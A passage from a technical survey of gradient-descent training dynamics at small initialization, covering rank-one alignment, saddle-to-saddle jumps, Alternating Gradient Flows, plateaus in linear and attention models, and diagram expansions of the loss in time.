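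Bantzis and colleagues then show that once the signals are nearly rank one, they stay that way in all later layers, where the ReLU also has almost no effect. For layer j of the fastest escape direction, the share outside the largest singular value is at most

8c/(√j − c), with c = R√(2 ln R),

provided j is greater than c². For large j, the second singular value is thus smaller than the first by a factor of at least order j^(1/4).

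The early layers of the fastest direction need not have rank one. In the paper's counterexample, eight points equally spaced on a circle have targets that alternate between 1 and −1. In a three-layer network, the best direction with rank one in every layer has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.414, while a direction with rank two in the first layer has speed 0.5. The faster direction uses four first-layer neurons to compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which separates the points on the axes from those on the diagonals. Gradient descent on the sphere found it more often as the network got wider.

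The same dataset shows how loose the layer-by-layer bound is. If the best speed stays at 0.5 in deeper networks, R is 16 and the bound falls below 1 only after about 115,000 layers. The sum of the shares is more informative, because it implies that at most 11 layers can have more than half of their signals' squared size outside the largest singular value. On MNIST, a six-layer network already had one dominant singular value in every layer after the loss first dropped, most clearly in layers 4 to 6.

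Kumar and Haupt prove that N has critical points with rank-one hidden layers for any depth and any data. Solving a smaller problem for a single direction in the input space is enough to find one. In 30 trials with random data, gradient ascent on N always ended at hidden weights that were rank one almost to numerical precision, so the circle may be an unusual case.

### When alignment prevents a fit

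Alignment simplifies the network, but it can remove directions that the network needs later. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* gives a 2026 counterexample with a single neuron and two training examples with positive targets. The inputs form an obtuse angle, and only the second activates the neuron at the start. Fitting the second example moves the weights further from the region where the first input would activate the neuron, so the neuron never fits the first example.

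Boursier and Flammarion prove that this can happen even in an infinitely wide network, where one might expect some other neuron to cover the missing example. One dataset that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, each with a second coordinate of 1 for the bias, and targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons can fit it exactly with a V-shaped function.

Since all the targets are positive and every pair of inputs has a positive dot product, G has only one extremal vector, the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which is (0, 2.1). Every neuron with a positive output weight turns toward this vector unless it starts inactive on all three examples. The aligned neurons are active on every example, so together they behave like a linear model. They converge to the least-squares fit, which predicts 0.7 at all three points, with errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3 and a loss of 0.27.

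A neuron with a positive output weight, active only on the right-hand example, could still lower the loss, but none remains. With these errors, w·D(w) is never negative, so neurons with negative output weights can only shrink or stay still, and they do not help. The result holds at every width once α is below a threshold that depends only on the data.

This is consistent with the known proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss. Those proofs require neurons to keep covering every direction during training, which is guaranteed for smooth activations or for ReLU with infinitely many examples. For a ReLU network with finitely many examples, alignment can leave some directions without neurons.

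Maennel and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that positive targets can leave only one extremal vector. They argued that with a realistic, finite α, some small neurons remain in other directions and can grow later. Boursier and Flammarion showed, by deriving a threshold, that the failure can also occur at finite α.

In the three-point example, either of two changes lets the network reach zero loss. The first is to start some neurons with |a| smaller than ‖w‖, so that their output weights can change sign during alignment. The second is to use leaky ReLU in a wide enough network, because neurons that would have been inactive under ReLU then keep moving slowly. Boursier and Flammarion expect both changes to fail on more complicated data. In one of their experiments, a network that started with some |a| below ‖w‖ still got stuck with the equivalent of five neurons when the data required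 eight.

They expect such failures mainly when there are at least about as many examples as input dimensions. With many more dimensions than examples, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example hardly affects the others. Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien (2025) prove in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that, for n examples, about ln(n) neurons are enough to reach zero loss with high probability if the input dimension is at least of order n². Their result does not require small initial weights.

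### Two neurons that align and then separate

Alignment does less harm when the data cover every direction. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with two neurons that learns the sum of two other ReLU neurons, called teachers, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. The loss is an average over all possible Gaussian inputs.

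Only the hidden weights are trained, so the leading term has degree one. The neurons turn at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖, so when α is small they align almost at once and the loss starts to fall without an initial plateau. Both neurons turn toward the bisector of the two teacher vectors, where the correlation with the teachers is greatest. They then grow until they reach a saddle where they are nearly identical. For teachers at 90 degrees, each neuron has length 0.755 at this saddle, and the loss has fallen from 0.66 to 0.09.

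At this saddle, any difference between the neurons grows exponentially. When the teachers are at 90 degrees to each other, a difference in their plane grows at a rate of 0.60, and a difference perpendicular to it grows at half that rate. Li and colleagues prove that, from almost every starting point, each neuron ends up matching a different teacher.

The neurons can separate because some inputs always lie close to each neuron's kink. Even a small difference in direction then changes which inputs activate a neuron. In the three-point example, however, the same inputs activate all the aligned neurons, so a small difference between them has no effect on the errors.

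The time to separate is again logarithmic. If the initial weights are Gaussian with standard deviation α in d dimensions and α is small compared with 1/d, it is about

(1/μ − 1) ln(1/α) + ½ ln d

plus a bounded constant, where μ is the faster growth rate at the saddle. The proof requires the neurons to start on the same side along the bisector and on opposite sides along the difference between the teachers, among other conditions that a random start meets with constant probability. In experiments at α = 10⁻⁴, the separation time grew roughly in proportion to ln d, while the time from separation to a close fit barely changed.

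## Following training past the first drop in the loss

The expansion around zero weights treats the residual, the part of the target that the network still gets wrong, as constant. At the escape time the residual is no longer constant, because some weights have grown to order one. There is nothing left to learn by then in the two-weight example, but in a larger network many weights are usually still tiny, and we can expand the loss again in those weights alone.

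Once the large weights have settled at a critical point of the loss with the small weights at zero, we can expand the loss again in the small weights around that point, which is usually another saddle. For a two-layer network with squared loss, the leading term is again minus a correlation, now between the small units' output and the new residual r = y − f instead of the target y.

The small weights have already grown beyond scale α when this second stage begins. In the earlier example with target strengths 2 and 1, the stronger pair escapes at t = ½ ln(1/α). By then the weaker pair's weights have reached α^(1/2), so it needs only another ½ ln(1/α) to escape. At α = 0.01, it escapes at t = 4.6. Resetting its weights to α after the first drop would delay the escape to t = 6.9.

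Small differences between large weights carry over too. In the two-neuron ReLU network of Li and colleagues, let R be the neurons' average initial length and a their initial difference along the line between the two teachers. On the way to the saddle where the neurons nearly coincide, this difference grows by a factor of about R^(−μ), where μ is its growth rate at the saddle. The separation time is therefore

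(1/μ) ln(R^μ/a),

up to a bounded constant. For perpendicular teachers with R = 10⁻⁴ and a = 10⁻⁵, this is about 10. If the difference were still 10⁻⁵ on arrival, separating would take about 19.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues turned the restart into Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), an algorithm for two-layer networks. It divides the hidden neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, with weights of order one. All neurons start dormant, and AGF then alternates between two steps.

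The first step is utility maximization. The utility of dormant neuron i now uses the current residual in place of the target,

Uᵢ(θᵢ) = E[fᵢ(x; θᵢ)·r(x)].

Each dormant neuron moves independently, and its direction vᵢ climbs the utility on the unit sphere. The algorithm keeps a running total for each one, the accumulated utility

Sᵢ(t) = κ∫₀ᵗ Uᵢ(vᵢ(s)) ds.

By the earlier escape-time formulas, a neuron with initial norm ρᵢ reaches norm 1 when Sᵢ reaches a threshold, which is ln(1/ρᵢ) for κ = 2 and (ρᵢ^(−(κ−2)) − 1)/(κ−2) for larger κ. The first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active, and the time this happens is the jump time. The other neurons keep the norms and directions they have at that time.

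The second step is cost minimization. The active neurons, including the new one, follow gradient flow on the loss until they converge, while the dormant neurons stay at zero. AGF treats this step as instantaneous because, as α shrinks, its duration stays bounded while the waits between jumps grow. This step gives a new loss level and a new residual for the next round. The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

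For κ = 2 and small α, the directions settle early in the wait, so mainly each neuron's size and sign carry over to the next round. For larger κ, a neuron can still be only partly aligned when the next round begins, and computing the exact jump time then requires tracking its direction. Kunin and colleagues often use a lower bound on the jump time instead, assuming that every neuron has its maximum utility from the start.

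### Two correlated features, by hand

In a two-layer diagonal linear network, each input feature xᵢ has its own coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and the output is the sum of the βᵢxᵢ. Start with uᵢ = √2·α and vᵢ = 0, and let gᵢ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow, duᵢ/dt = gᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = gᵢuᵢ, so uᵢ + vᵢ grows at rate gᵢ and uᵢ − vᵢ shrinks at the same rate. Multiplying out gives an exact formula,

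βᵢ(t) = α² sinh(2Gᵢ(t)),

where Gᵢ is the integral of gᵢ up to time t. Now measure both quantities in units of ln(1/α), with T = t/ln(1/α) and sᵢ = Gᵢ/ln(1/α). For small α, the size of βᵢ is about ½α^(2(1−|sᵢ|)) unless sᵢ is close to zero, where βᵢ is smaller still. So βᵢ is practically zero while sᵢ lies between −1 and 1. It can be large and positive only at sᵢ = 1, and large and negative only at sᵢ = −1. The value of sᵢ cannot go further, because βᵢ would blow up. In the limit, |sᵢ| is the accumulated utility as a fraction of its threshold.

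These rules are enough to solve an example from Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Two features have variances 1 and 0.1 and covariance 0.2, and the target is −0.2x₁ + 2x₂. (The paper prints the second variance as −0.2, evidently a misprint, since 0.1 reproduces the saddles it lists.) With the loss ½E[(y − f)²],

g₁ = 0.2 − β₁ − 0.2β₂, g₂ = 0.16 − 0.2β₁ − 0.1β₂.

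At zero weights, g₁ = 0.2 and g₂ = 0.16, so s₁ reaches 1 first, at T = 5, when s₂ is at 0.8. The first coefficient then jumps to 0.2, where g₁ = 0. Because the features are correlated, this lowers g₂ to 0.12. At that rate, s₂ needs 1.67 more units of T to grow from 0.8 to 1, compared with 8.33 if it were starting from 0.

Both s₁ and s₂ now equal 1, so neither coefficient can be negative. This rules out the best fit, which has β₁ = −0.2. The best fit without negative coefficients is β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1.6, so the first feature, which the network had already learned, becomes dormant again. At this fit, g₁ = −0.12, so s₁ takes 16.7 units to fall from 1 to −1, which it must do before β₁ can become negative.

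| T at the jump | s₁ | s₂ | β₁ after the jump | β₂ after the jump | Loss after the jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 6.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 23.3 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying by ln(1/α) gives the flow times. For α = 10⁻⁴ the jumps come at about t = 46, 61 and 215.

### Fourier features in order of size

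Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, AGF gives the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm in the limit as α goes to zero. In their simulations, the loss curve of gradient flow approached the predicted staircase as α shrank.

In fully connected linear networks, mixing the neurons in the first layer and undoing the mixing in the second leaves the output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues therefore apply AGF to singular directions, which activate one at a time, rather than to individual neurons. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, this reproduces the earlier escape times, ln(1/α)/σ for singular value σ. Their formula for correlated inputs is a conjecture, but it also predicted the simulated training well.

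The main new application is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Interpretability researchers had found that networks trained on this task develop Fourier features, meaning weights shaped like cosine waves, but there was no theory of how these features emerge and in what order.

Kunin and colleagues encode the number a as a fixed list of p values, shifted cyclically by a places. Each hidden neuron applies one set of weights to the encoding of a and another to the encoding of b, adds the two results and squares the sum. The square contains the product of the two results. If both sets of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency, this product contains a wave that depends only on a + b, which is what the task needs.

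κ is 3 when the output weights are counted. A neuron's utility is greatest when all its weights are waves at the frequency with the largest Fourier coefficient in the encoding, and this maximum is proportional to c³, where c is the size of that coefficient. Once at least six neurons with suitable phases are active at this frequency, they can fit it completely, and the loss falls by c²/p. The utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form with that frequency removed, so it is greatest at the frequency with the next largest coefficient.

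One test used p = 20, 18 neurons and an encoding made of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives an initial loss of 6.56 and later levels of 1.56, 0.31 and 0. Halving a wave's coefficient lowers its maximum utility by a factor of eight, so the weaker waves take much longer to learn. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical run of AGF from the same initialization closely matched gradient descent.

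The proofs cover the individual steps. To connect the steps, Kunin and colleagues assume that a whole group of neurons activates together, although AGF normally activates one at a time. The predicted order also depends on the encoding. Most earlier work used one-hot encoding, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its coefficients all have the same size, so the data don't determine an order among the frequencies, and any order has to come from the initial weights.

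### How much of the sequence has a proof

The most complete result is for two-layer diagonal networks. Pesme and Flammarion prove that, with time in units of ln(1/α), the path of β converges to the jump process uniformly on any closed interval without a jump. The data need only be in general position, which holds almost surely for data from a continuous distribution. If many coefficient vectors fit the data, the process ends at the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values). *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) adapts the proof to training that starts from pretrained coefficients, which make the initial values of s non-zero.

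Under the algorithm, the flow can leave a saddle in a direction other than the one with the most negative curvature, contrary to a common belief. Suppose one dormant coefficient has s = 0.9 and g = 0.1, and another has s = 0.5 and g = 0.2. The curvature is more negative for the second, but the first jumps because it needs only 1 more unit of T, while the second needs 2.5.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to deeper diagonal networks with general initial directions. In these networks, the next coefficient to grow is the one with the smallest ratio of remaining distance to speed. The speed is |gᵢ|, and the full distance depends on the ratios between the initial weights. For a three-layer coefficient whose weights start at α, α and α/2, the full distance is 1.21 toward large positive values and 2.42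 toward large negative ones.

These distances also affect the final solution. The limit minimizes a weighted ℓ₁ norm in which each coefficient is weighted by its distance, so in this example a negative value adds twice as much to the norm as a positive value of the same size. The initial direction can therefore determine which features the network uses, even as α goes to zero. The theorem gives less information about the path than Pesme and Flammarion's. It shows that the flow passes arbitrarily close to each predicted saddle, and it assumes there are never ties for the next coefficient.

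For deep fully connected linear networks, Jacot and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the flow visits saddles of increasing rank, and supported this with a theorem about the path between the first two. For two-layer networks, Kunin and colleagues also conjectured the loss levels and the times of the jumps between saddles. We lack mathematical control over how the dormant directions realign after each jump when the inputs are correlated.

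In 2025, Kumar and Haupt characterized the first saddle that gradient flow reaches after escaping the origin in homogeneous networks. Their result again does not cover ReLU networks. For two-layer ReLU networks, the jump process of Town and colleagues describes the whole training run, but only for orthogonal inputs. No one has yet proved in general that AGF matches gradient flow, and AGF does not extend beyond two layers.

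### Plateaus caused by the data or by the initialization

Zhang and colleagues explain why the function on each plateau is simpler than the final one. If a network at a critical point gains a hidden unit that has zero weights and outputs zero, it computes the same function, and the gradient is still zero. The same is true if the new unit copies an existing one and the two split the original unit's output weight between them. The critical points of narrow networks are therefore embedded in wider networks, usually as saddles.

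The second part of the account concerns invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on them. Two units with equal weights have equal gradients, so they stay equal, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. In ReLU networks, units whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay that way. In linear networks, any linear dependence between units persists. On each of these sets, a wide network behaves like a narrower one.

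In a transition, the flow leaves a saddle of effective width h and closely follows an invariant manifold of effective width h + 1 to a critical point of a network with h + 1 units. Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded points and manifolds exist in fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. Their argument that training stays near them is partly heuristic and covers only some two-layer networks.

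Training stays near such a manifold only if one component of the weights grows much faster than the rest. In a two-layer linear network, a direction shared by all the units outgrows the other directions because its singular value is larger, so the later plateaus come from the data. In linear self-attention, where κ is 3, one attention head that happens to start with larger weights outgrows the others, so plateaus can come from the initialization alone. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations.

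| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hidden units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values (linear network) or equal positive eigenvalues (attention) | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the gaps between the largest random starting values shrink.

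The loss can plateau during training even when the initial weights are not small. In the simulations, when a linear network started from large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation, the loss fell immediately, but plateaus still appeared later. The starting point was far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold.

Small initial weights are not sufficient either. A tanh network also develops rank-one weights early in training, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. But proportional units do not stay proportional once they leave this nearly linear range, so nothing keeps the network near the function of a single unit, and it generally skips the later saddles.

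### Attention that focuses and then spreads out

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply repeated expansion to a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. In the training data, each token repeats the previous one with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn at random from a fixed distribution in which one token is common and the rest are equally rare.

When the loss is expanded around zero weights, its leading term has degree two and contains only the embedding and output weights. The attention weights first appear in terms of degree six. The embedding and output weights therefore grow first and become rank one, in a time of order ln(1/α), while the attention weights stay near their initial size. The network then approaches a second critical point, where it predicts the overall token frequencies regardless of the input.

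When we expand the loss again at this point, the attention term has degree two in the weights that are still small, because four of its six factors are embedding and output weights, which are now of order one. In this stage, called the focus stage, the query and key weights grow exponentially along a single direction, and every token starts to attend more to the common token.

The growing attention then pushes the common token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings in opposite directions, which gradually weakens the rare tokens' attention to the common one. Chen and colleagues call this dilution.

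To reduce the loss further, the network has to distinguish the rare tokens from one another. If they are all equally frequent, the flow can reach a degenerate critical point, where the linear approximation has no direction of escape. In a version with three tokens, Chen and colleagues changed the frequencies of the two rare ones by a small amount δ in opposite directions. A new embedding direction could then grow at a rate proportional to δ, so escape takes longer when the frequencies are more similar.

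When the model was trained on synthetic data with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the stages appeared in the predicted order, and the cycle then repeated for the second most common token. The same architecture, trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText) and simple children's stories (TinyStories), also focused on frequent tokens such as "the" and later lost that focus. However, the theory only analyses the flow near each critical point, and relies on experiments to show that training moves from one to the next. It also doesn't cover multiple layers, multiple heads or layer normalization.

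### Ties, returns to zero and merged plateaus

When growth rates are tied, training skips the intermediate stages. For example, if the largest singular value of a two-layer linear network occurs three times, the network goes straight from rank zero to rank three. Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm allows several coefficients to jump at once, but an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time does not. Near-ties are more common in practice, and they separate into distinct stages only when α is extremely small.

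A neuron that becomes dormant again should not be restarted as if it were new. In the two-feature example, s₁ is still 1 when β₁ shrinks to zero. Finite steps add a separate error, because the return to zero follows a conservation law that holds exactly only for gradient flow. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with a step size of 0.1, a coefficient changed sign without returning to its initial scale.

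The most common problem is that α is too large. In the two-feature example, the plateau after the first jump lasts 1.67 ln(1/α), while the next drop takes roughly 15 units of time whatever α is. At α = 0.01 the predicted plateau is 7.7 units long, so the first two drops merge. At α = 10⁻¹⁰ it is 38 units long and easy to see. The last plateau, which lasts 16.7 ln(1/α), is visible in both cases.

Pesme and Flammarion give no rate of convergence and observe that the approximation quickly gets worse after each saddle. Zhao and colleagues started their experiment at an initialization scale of 10⁻⁶⁰. Zhang and colleagues found that at more ordinary scales the plateaus fade gradually, but the network still learns simpler functions first. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps, and suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions.

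## Expanding the loss in time instead of scale

We can also expand the loss as a power series in the training time t, without assuming anything about α, and average each coefficient over random initial weights. The averaged coefficients are polynomials in the variance of the weights and in the sizes of the model and target, so we can see which of these matters most in a given run.

### The first coefficients for two random weights

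Now let the weights a and b in the two-weight loss, ½ − ab + ½a²b², start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation α. The average of ab is zero and the average of a²b² is α⁴, so the mean loss starts at ½(1 + α⁴).

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient:

dL/dt = −(a² + b²)(1 − 2ab + a²b²).

The product of a² + b² with 1 averages to 2α². Its product with −2ab contains only odd powers of a and b, so it averages to zero. The last product is a⁴b² + a²b⁴, which averages to 6α⁶ because the fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3α⁴. The initial slope of the mean loss is therefore

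−(2α² + 6α⁶).

If the target is s instead of 1, the first term becomes 2s²α² and the second stays the same. So the α² term comes from the target, while the α⁶ term comes from the shrinking of the model's output, which would happen even with a target of zero. The two terms are equal at α ≈ 0.76. At α = 0.01 the second term is 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the first, and at α = 2 it is 48 times as large.

Differentiating once more gives

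mean loss = ½(1 + α⁴) − (2α² + 6α⁶)t + (14α⁴ + 66α⁸)t² − ….

The expansion in α groups the same terms differently. At leading order it collects the α² terms from every power of t, which add up to −α² sinh 2t. The truncated series in t keeps every power of α but only a few powers of t, so it approximates the loss poorly along a plateau. For the usual start a = b = α = 0.01, the exact loss at t = 3 is 0.462. Truncating the series after t, t⁴ and t⁸ gives 0.499, 0.489 and 0.466, whereas the leading-order expansion in α gives 0.460.

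### Where the series converges

From the same start, the product ab is 1/(1 + (1/α² − 1)e^(−2t)). For real t this is always finite, but it has a pole where e^(2t) = −(1/α² − 1), which happens at the complex times

t = ½ ln(1/α² − 1) ± iπ/2 ≈ 4.61 ± 1.57i.

A power series around t = 0 converges only up to the distance to the nearest pole, √(4.61² + 1.57²) ≈ 4.87. The series in t therefore stops converging at about the same point as the series in α, partway through the drop in the loss.

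Averaging over Gaussian weights makes the convergence worse. If both weights start at w > 1, the pole lies at the real, negative time ½ ln(1 − 1/w²). For w = 10 this is −0.005, so the series from that start diverges beyond t = 0.005. Because Gaussian weights have no upper limit, the averaged series diverges for every nonzero t, however small α is. The coefficients of the highest power of α begin ½, 6, 66, 800 and 11,040, and eventually grow like factorials. The mean loss itself is well behaved for positive t, but to recover it from the series, one has to find a formula that generates the coefficients and use it instead of the sum.

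### Diagrams for larger models

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, expand the loss in time for a family of models that includes the two-weight example. The target is a tensor, an array of numbers with κ indices that each run from 1 to p. (A matrix is a tensor with two indices.) Specifically, it is the identity tensor, which is 1 where all the indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. The model is a CP decomposition, a sum of m terms that are each a product of κ weight vectors. With κ = 2, the model is a two-layer linear network with m hidden units that learns to copy its p inputs, and with p = m = 1 as well, it is the two-weight example. As usual, κ is the degree of the loss's leading term in the weights.

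The loss is ½D − R plus a constant, where R is the correlation between output and target, and D is the squared output. In the two-weight example, R = ab and D = a²b². In larger models, R and D are sums over many indices, which can be tracked with a diagram. Each index is a node, and each weight is an edge that joins a hidden-unit node to a coordinate node.

Under gradient flow, the time derivative of any polynomial G in the weights is minus the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the loss. One can compute this dot product by merging diagrams, which means deleting an edge from G and a matching edge from the loss, joining the two diagrams at the loose ends, and summing over all possible choices. For example, merging ab with itself gives b² if the deleted edges are a, and a² if they are b. The sum a² + b² is the target's contribution to the slope above.

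Averaging over the initial weights means pairing edges. The average of a product of Gaussians is a sum over all ways to split the factors into pairs, which is why a⁴ averages to 3α⁴. Different weights are uncorrelated, so a pair contributes only if both edges stand for the same weight, which requires their end nodes to coincide. Each remaining node is a free index and contributes a factor of p if it is a coordinate node or m if it is a hidden node. A pairing that leaves q coordinate nodes and n hidden nodes in a diagram with 2l edges therefore contributes p^q mⁿα^(2l).

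For κ = 2, carrying this out for the first derivative gives an initial slope of

−2pmα² − 2p²m(p + m + 1)α⁶.

With p = m = 1 this is the earlier result. When p and m are large, the 1 in the bracket is negligible, because it comes from pairings that merge too many nodes. Both p and m have to stay, since either could be the larger. Yarotsky and colleagues apply this selection at every order in t. They drop a term if another term has the same power of α and at least as high powers of p and m. They prove which terms survive when the κ weight vectors are independent, and when they are all equal and κ is even.

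Size already matters as much as α in the initial slope. The model's own part of the slope is p(p + m + 1)α⁴ times the target's part. The two parts are equal at α = 0.76 when p = m = 1, but at α = 0.084 when p = m = 100. With p = m = 100 and α = 0.1, two thirds of the initial slope comes from the model shrinking its own output.

These diagrams come from physics and are named after Richard Feynman. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, used them to calculate how the training of a wide network differs from its infinite-width limit. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, described training by an infinite chain of equations, in which each quantity's rate of change depends on the next quantity. Neither paper counts the diagrams precisely enough to give a particular model's whole loss curve.

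### A map of training regimes

The surviving terms form a polygon when plotted by their exponents, and the terms on each side or corner dominate under a different scaling of p, m and α. The main regimes for independent weight vectors are as follows.

| Regime | Number of terms m | Initialization scale α | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free evolution | Comparable to p^(κ−1) | p^(κ−1)α^κ → ∞ | Shrinks the initial output, as if the target were zero |
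| Lazy | Far above p^(κ−1) | mα^κ → ∞, while p^(κ−1)mα^(2κ) stays bounded | Fits the target with an almost linear model |
| Mean-field | Far above p^(κ−1) | mα^κ of order one | Changes the features; each unit responds to an average over all units |
| Small initialization | Comparable to p^(κ−1) | mα^κ → 0 | Escapes from the saddle at zero |
| Under-parameterized | Far below p^(κ−1) | p^(κ−1)α^κ of order one | Changes the features, with few units |

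For example, take κ = 2, p = 100 and m = 10,000. Then mα² = 1 at α = 0.01, and pmα⁴ = 1 at α ≈ 0.03. Training is roughly mean-field near α = 0.01 and lazy when α is a few times larger. Beyond that, the initial output is so large that most of the early loss is unrelated to the target. These statements describe limits, so the boundaries between regimes are not sharp in a model of this size.

A model that this table calls "under-parameterized" may still have enough terms to represent the identity tensor exactly, which takes only m = p terms for any κ. With κ = 3 and p = 10, the border between the wide and narrow regimes is at about 100 terms, so a model with 20 terms trains like a narrow one even though it has twice as many as it needs to represent the tensor.

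In the lazy regime, each coefficient of the loss contains at most two factors of the target, as in a model that is linear in its weights. The output entries with equal indices approach 1 as 1 − e^(−ct), where c is a constant, and the others stay near zero. Yarotsky and colleagues prove this for each coefficient of the time series. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products between the gradients of different outputs, stays constant during training.

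If the weight vectors are all equal and κ is even, the map has no lazy regime. For example, if the model has a single weight w and output w², the gradient of the output is 2w, so the kernel is 4w². This is four times the output, so the kernel can't stay constant while the output changes. The same argument works for a symmetric matrix model of any size.

### Summing the series

To get a loss curve, one still has to sum the surviving terms. One does this by finding a recurrence for the coefficients and converting it into a differential equation for their generating function.

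Free evolution with κ = 2 and m far below p is a short example. After s − 1 merges, a surviving diagram has 2(s + 1) edges, and each of them can merge with either of two matching edges in a new copy of D, which makes 4(s + 1) choices. Let Cₛ be the number of diagrams after s merges divided by s!, the factorial in the Taylor series. Then

sCₛ = 4(s + 1)Cₛ₋₁, with C₀ = 1.

For the function f(x) = C₀ + C₁x + C₂x² + …, multiplying each coefficient by its index is the same as applying x d/dx. The recurrence therefore becomes f′ = 4(2f + xf′), and its solution is f = (1 − 4x)^(−2). Setting x = −½pα²t gives

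L(t)/L(0) = (1 + 2pα²t)^(−2).

One can check this without diagrams. When m is far below p, the vectors of different hidden units are nearly perpendicular, so each unit shrinks independently. Each obeys dw/dt = −w³, the two-weight equation with a target of zero. Starting from w² = pα², w⁴ falls by the factor above. When m is far above p, averaging over the many hidden units keeps the tangent kernel nearly constant, so the output decays exponentially and L(t)/L(0) = e^(−4mα²t).

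Other regimes require a function of several variables because the recurrence also involves the powers of p, m and α. This function satisfies a partial differential equation. In the cases that Yarotsky and colleagues solve, the equation contains only first derivatives, and the method of characteristics reduces it to ordinary differential equations along certain curves.

### How the solutions compare with experiments

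The most complete solution is for the symmetric matrix model, which learns the identity as UᵀU, where U is an m × p weight matrix. The solution is a formula for the loss that covers every ratio of m to p and every initialization scale. In simulations with p = 512 and m = 256, 512 and 1,024, the loss closely followed the formula. With m = 8p and large initial weights, the formula worked even at p = 1, although it assumes large p.

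The summed expansion around t = 0 also gives the right final loss, which is zero if m is at least p and ½(p − m) otherwise. The model can also be solved without the expansion, because each eigenvalue λ of UᵀU follows the logistic equation dλ/dt = 4λ(1 − λ), and the distribution of the eigenvalues of a large random matrix is known. If m is below p, then p − m eigenvalues start at zero and stay there, and each adds ½ to the final loss. The agreement between the two solutions is therefore a good test of the summation method.

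For free evolution, the experiments covered tensors with κ = 3 and 4. With κ = 3 and independent vectors, the loss fell exponentially when p = 32 and m = 32,768, and as a power of time when p = m = 128, as predicted. With κ = 4 and equal vectors, the prediction is a power law at any width,

L(t)/L(0) = (1 + ct)^(−4/3),

where c depends on p, m and α. When p was small, the simulated curves differed from this at early times but approached it later on.

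Learning the identity target with κ = 4 and equal vectors is harder. The coefficients contain factorials, which Yarotsky and colleagues handle by Borel summation. They replace k! with the integral of uᵏe^(−u) over positive u and sum the series before integrating. The resulting integral converges only for negative t, so the formula describes gradient ascent. If p³α⁴ is below a threshold that depends on m/p², the output shrinks to zero and the loss settles at ½p. Above the threshold, the loss becomes infinite in a finite time. Runs with p = 64 confirmed the threshold, but there is still no formula for ordinary training in this model.

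### What remains unproved

The theorem about which terms survive is rigorous, but the derivation of a loss curve from it is not. Yarotsky and colleagues take the large-size limit of each coefficient separately and then sum the limits. This sum is not guaranteed to equal the limit of the actual loss, and the series may be only formal, meaning that its coefficients are well defined but it need not converge. They compare this with quantum field theory, where physicists have used diagrams successfully for decades without a general justification.

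The solved cases are also quite special. Their target is always either the identity tensor or zero. Free evolution involves no learning, and in the lazy regime the features hardly change. The symmetric matrix is the only solved case of ordinary training in which the model learns features from the target. The method should extend to other targets that can be written as diagrams and to multilayer networks with polynomial activations, but no one has worked out these cases.

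### Time or scale

For tensors with κ ≥ 3, we can compare the two expansions on nearly the same problem. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) keeps p and m fixed and lets α go to zero. The target is a sum of p perpendicular components, which may have different strengths. At leading order, each of the model's m terms grows toward each component independently. Each pair of a term and a component therefore has a clock, the time at which the term would blow up if the other components did not exist. The clocks are proportional to α^(−(κ−2)), like the escape times for any leading term of degree κ.

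The flow then goes through the clocks in order. Suppose term A has clocks 3 and 4 for components 1 and 2, and term B has clocks 5 and 9. At time 3, term A learns component 1. The clock at 4 has no effect because A is already in use, and the clock at 5 has no effect because component 1 is already learned. At time 9, term B learns component 2. Yarotsky and colleagues prove that, for almost every random start, the true gradient flow converges to this process as α goes to zero, except at the jumps.

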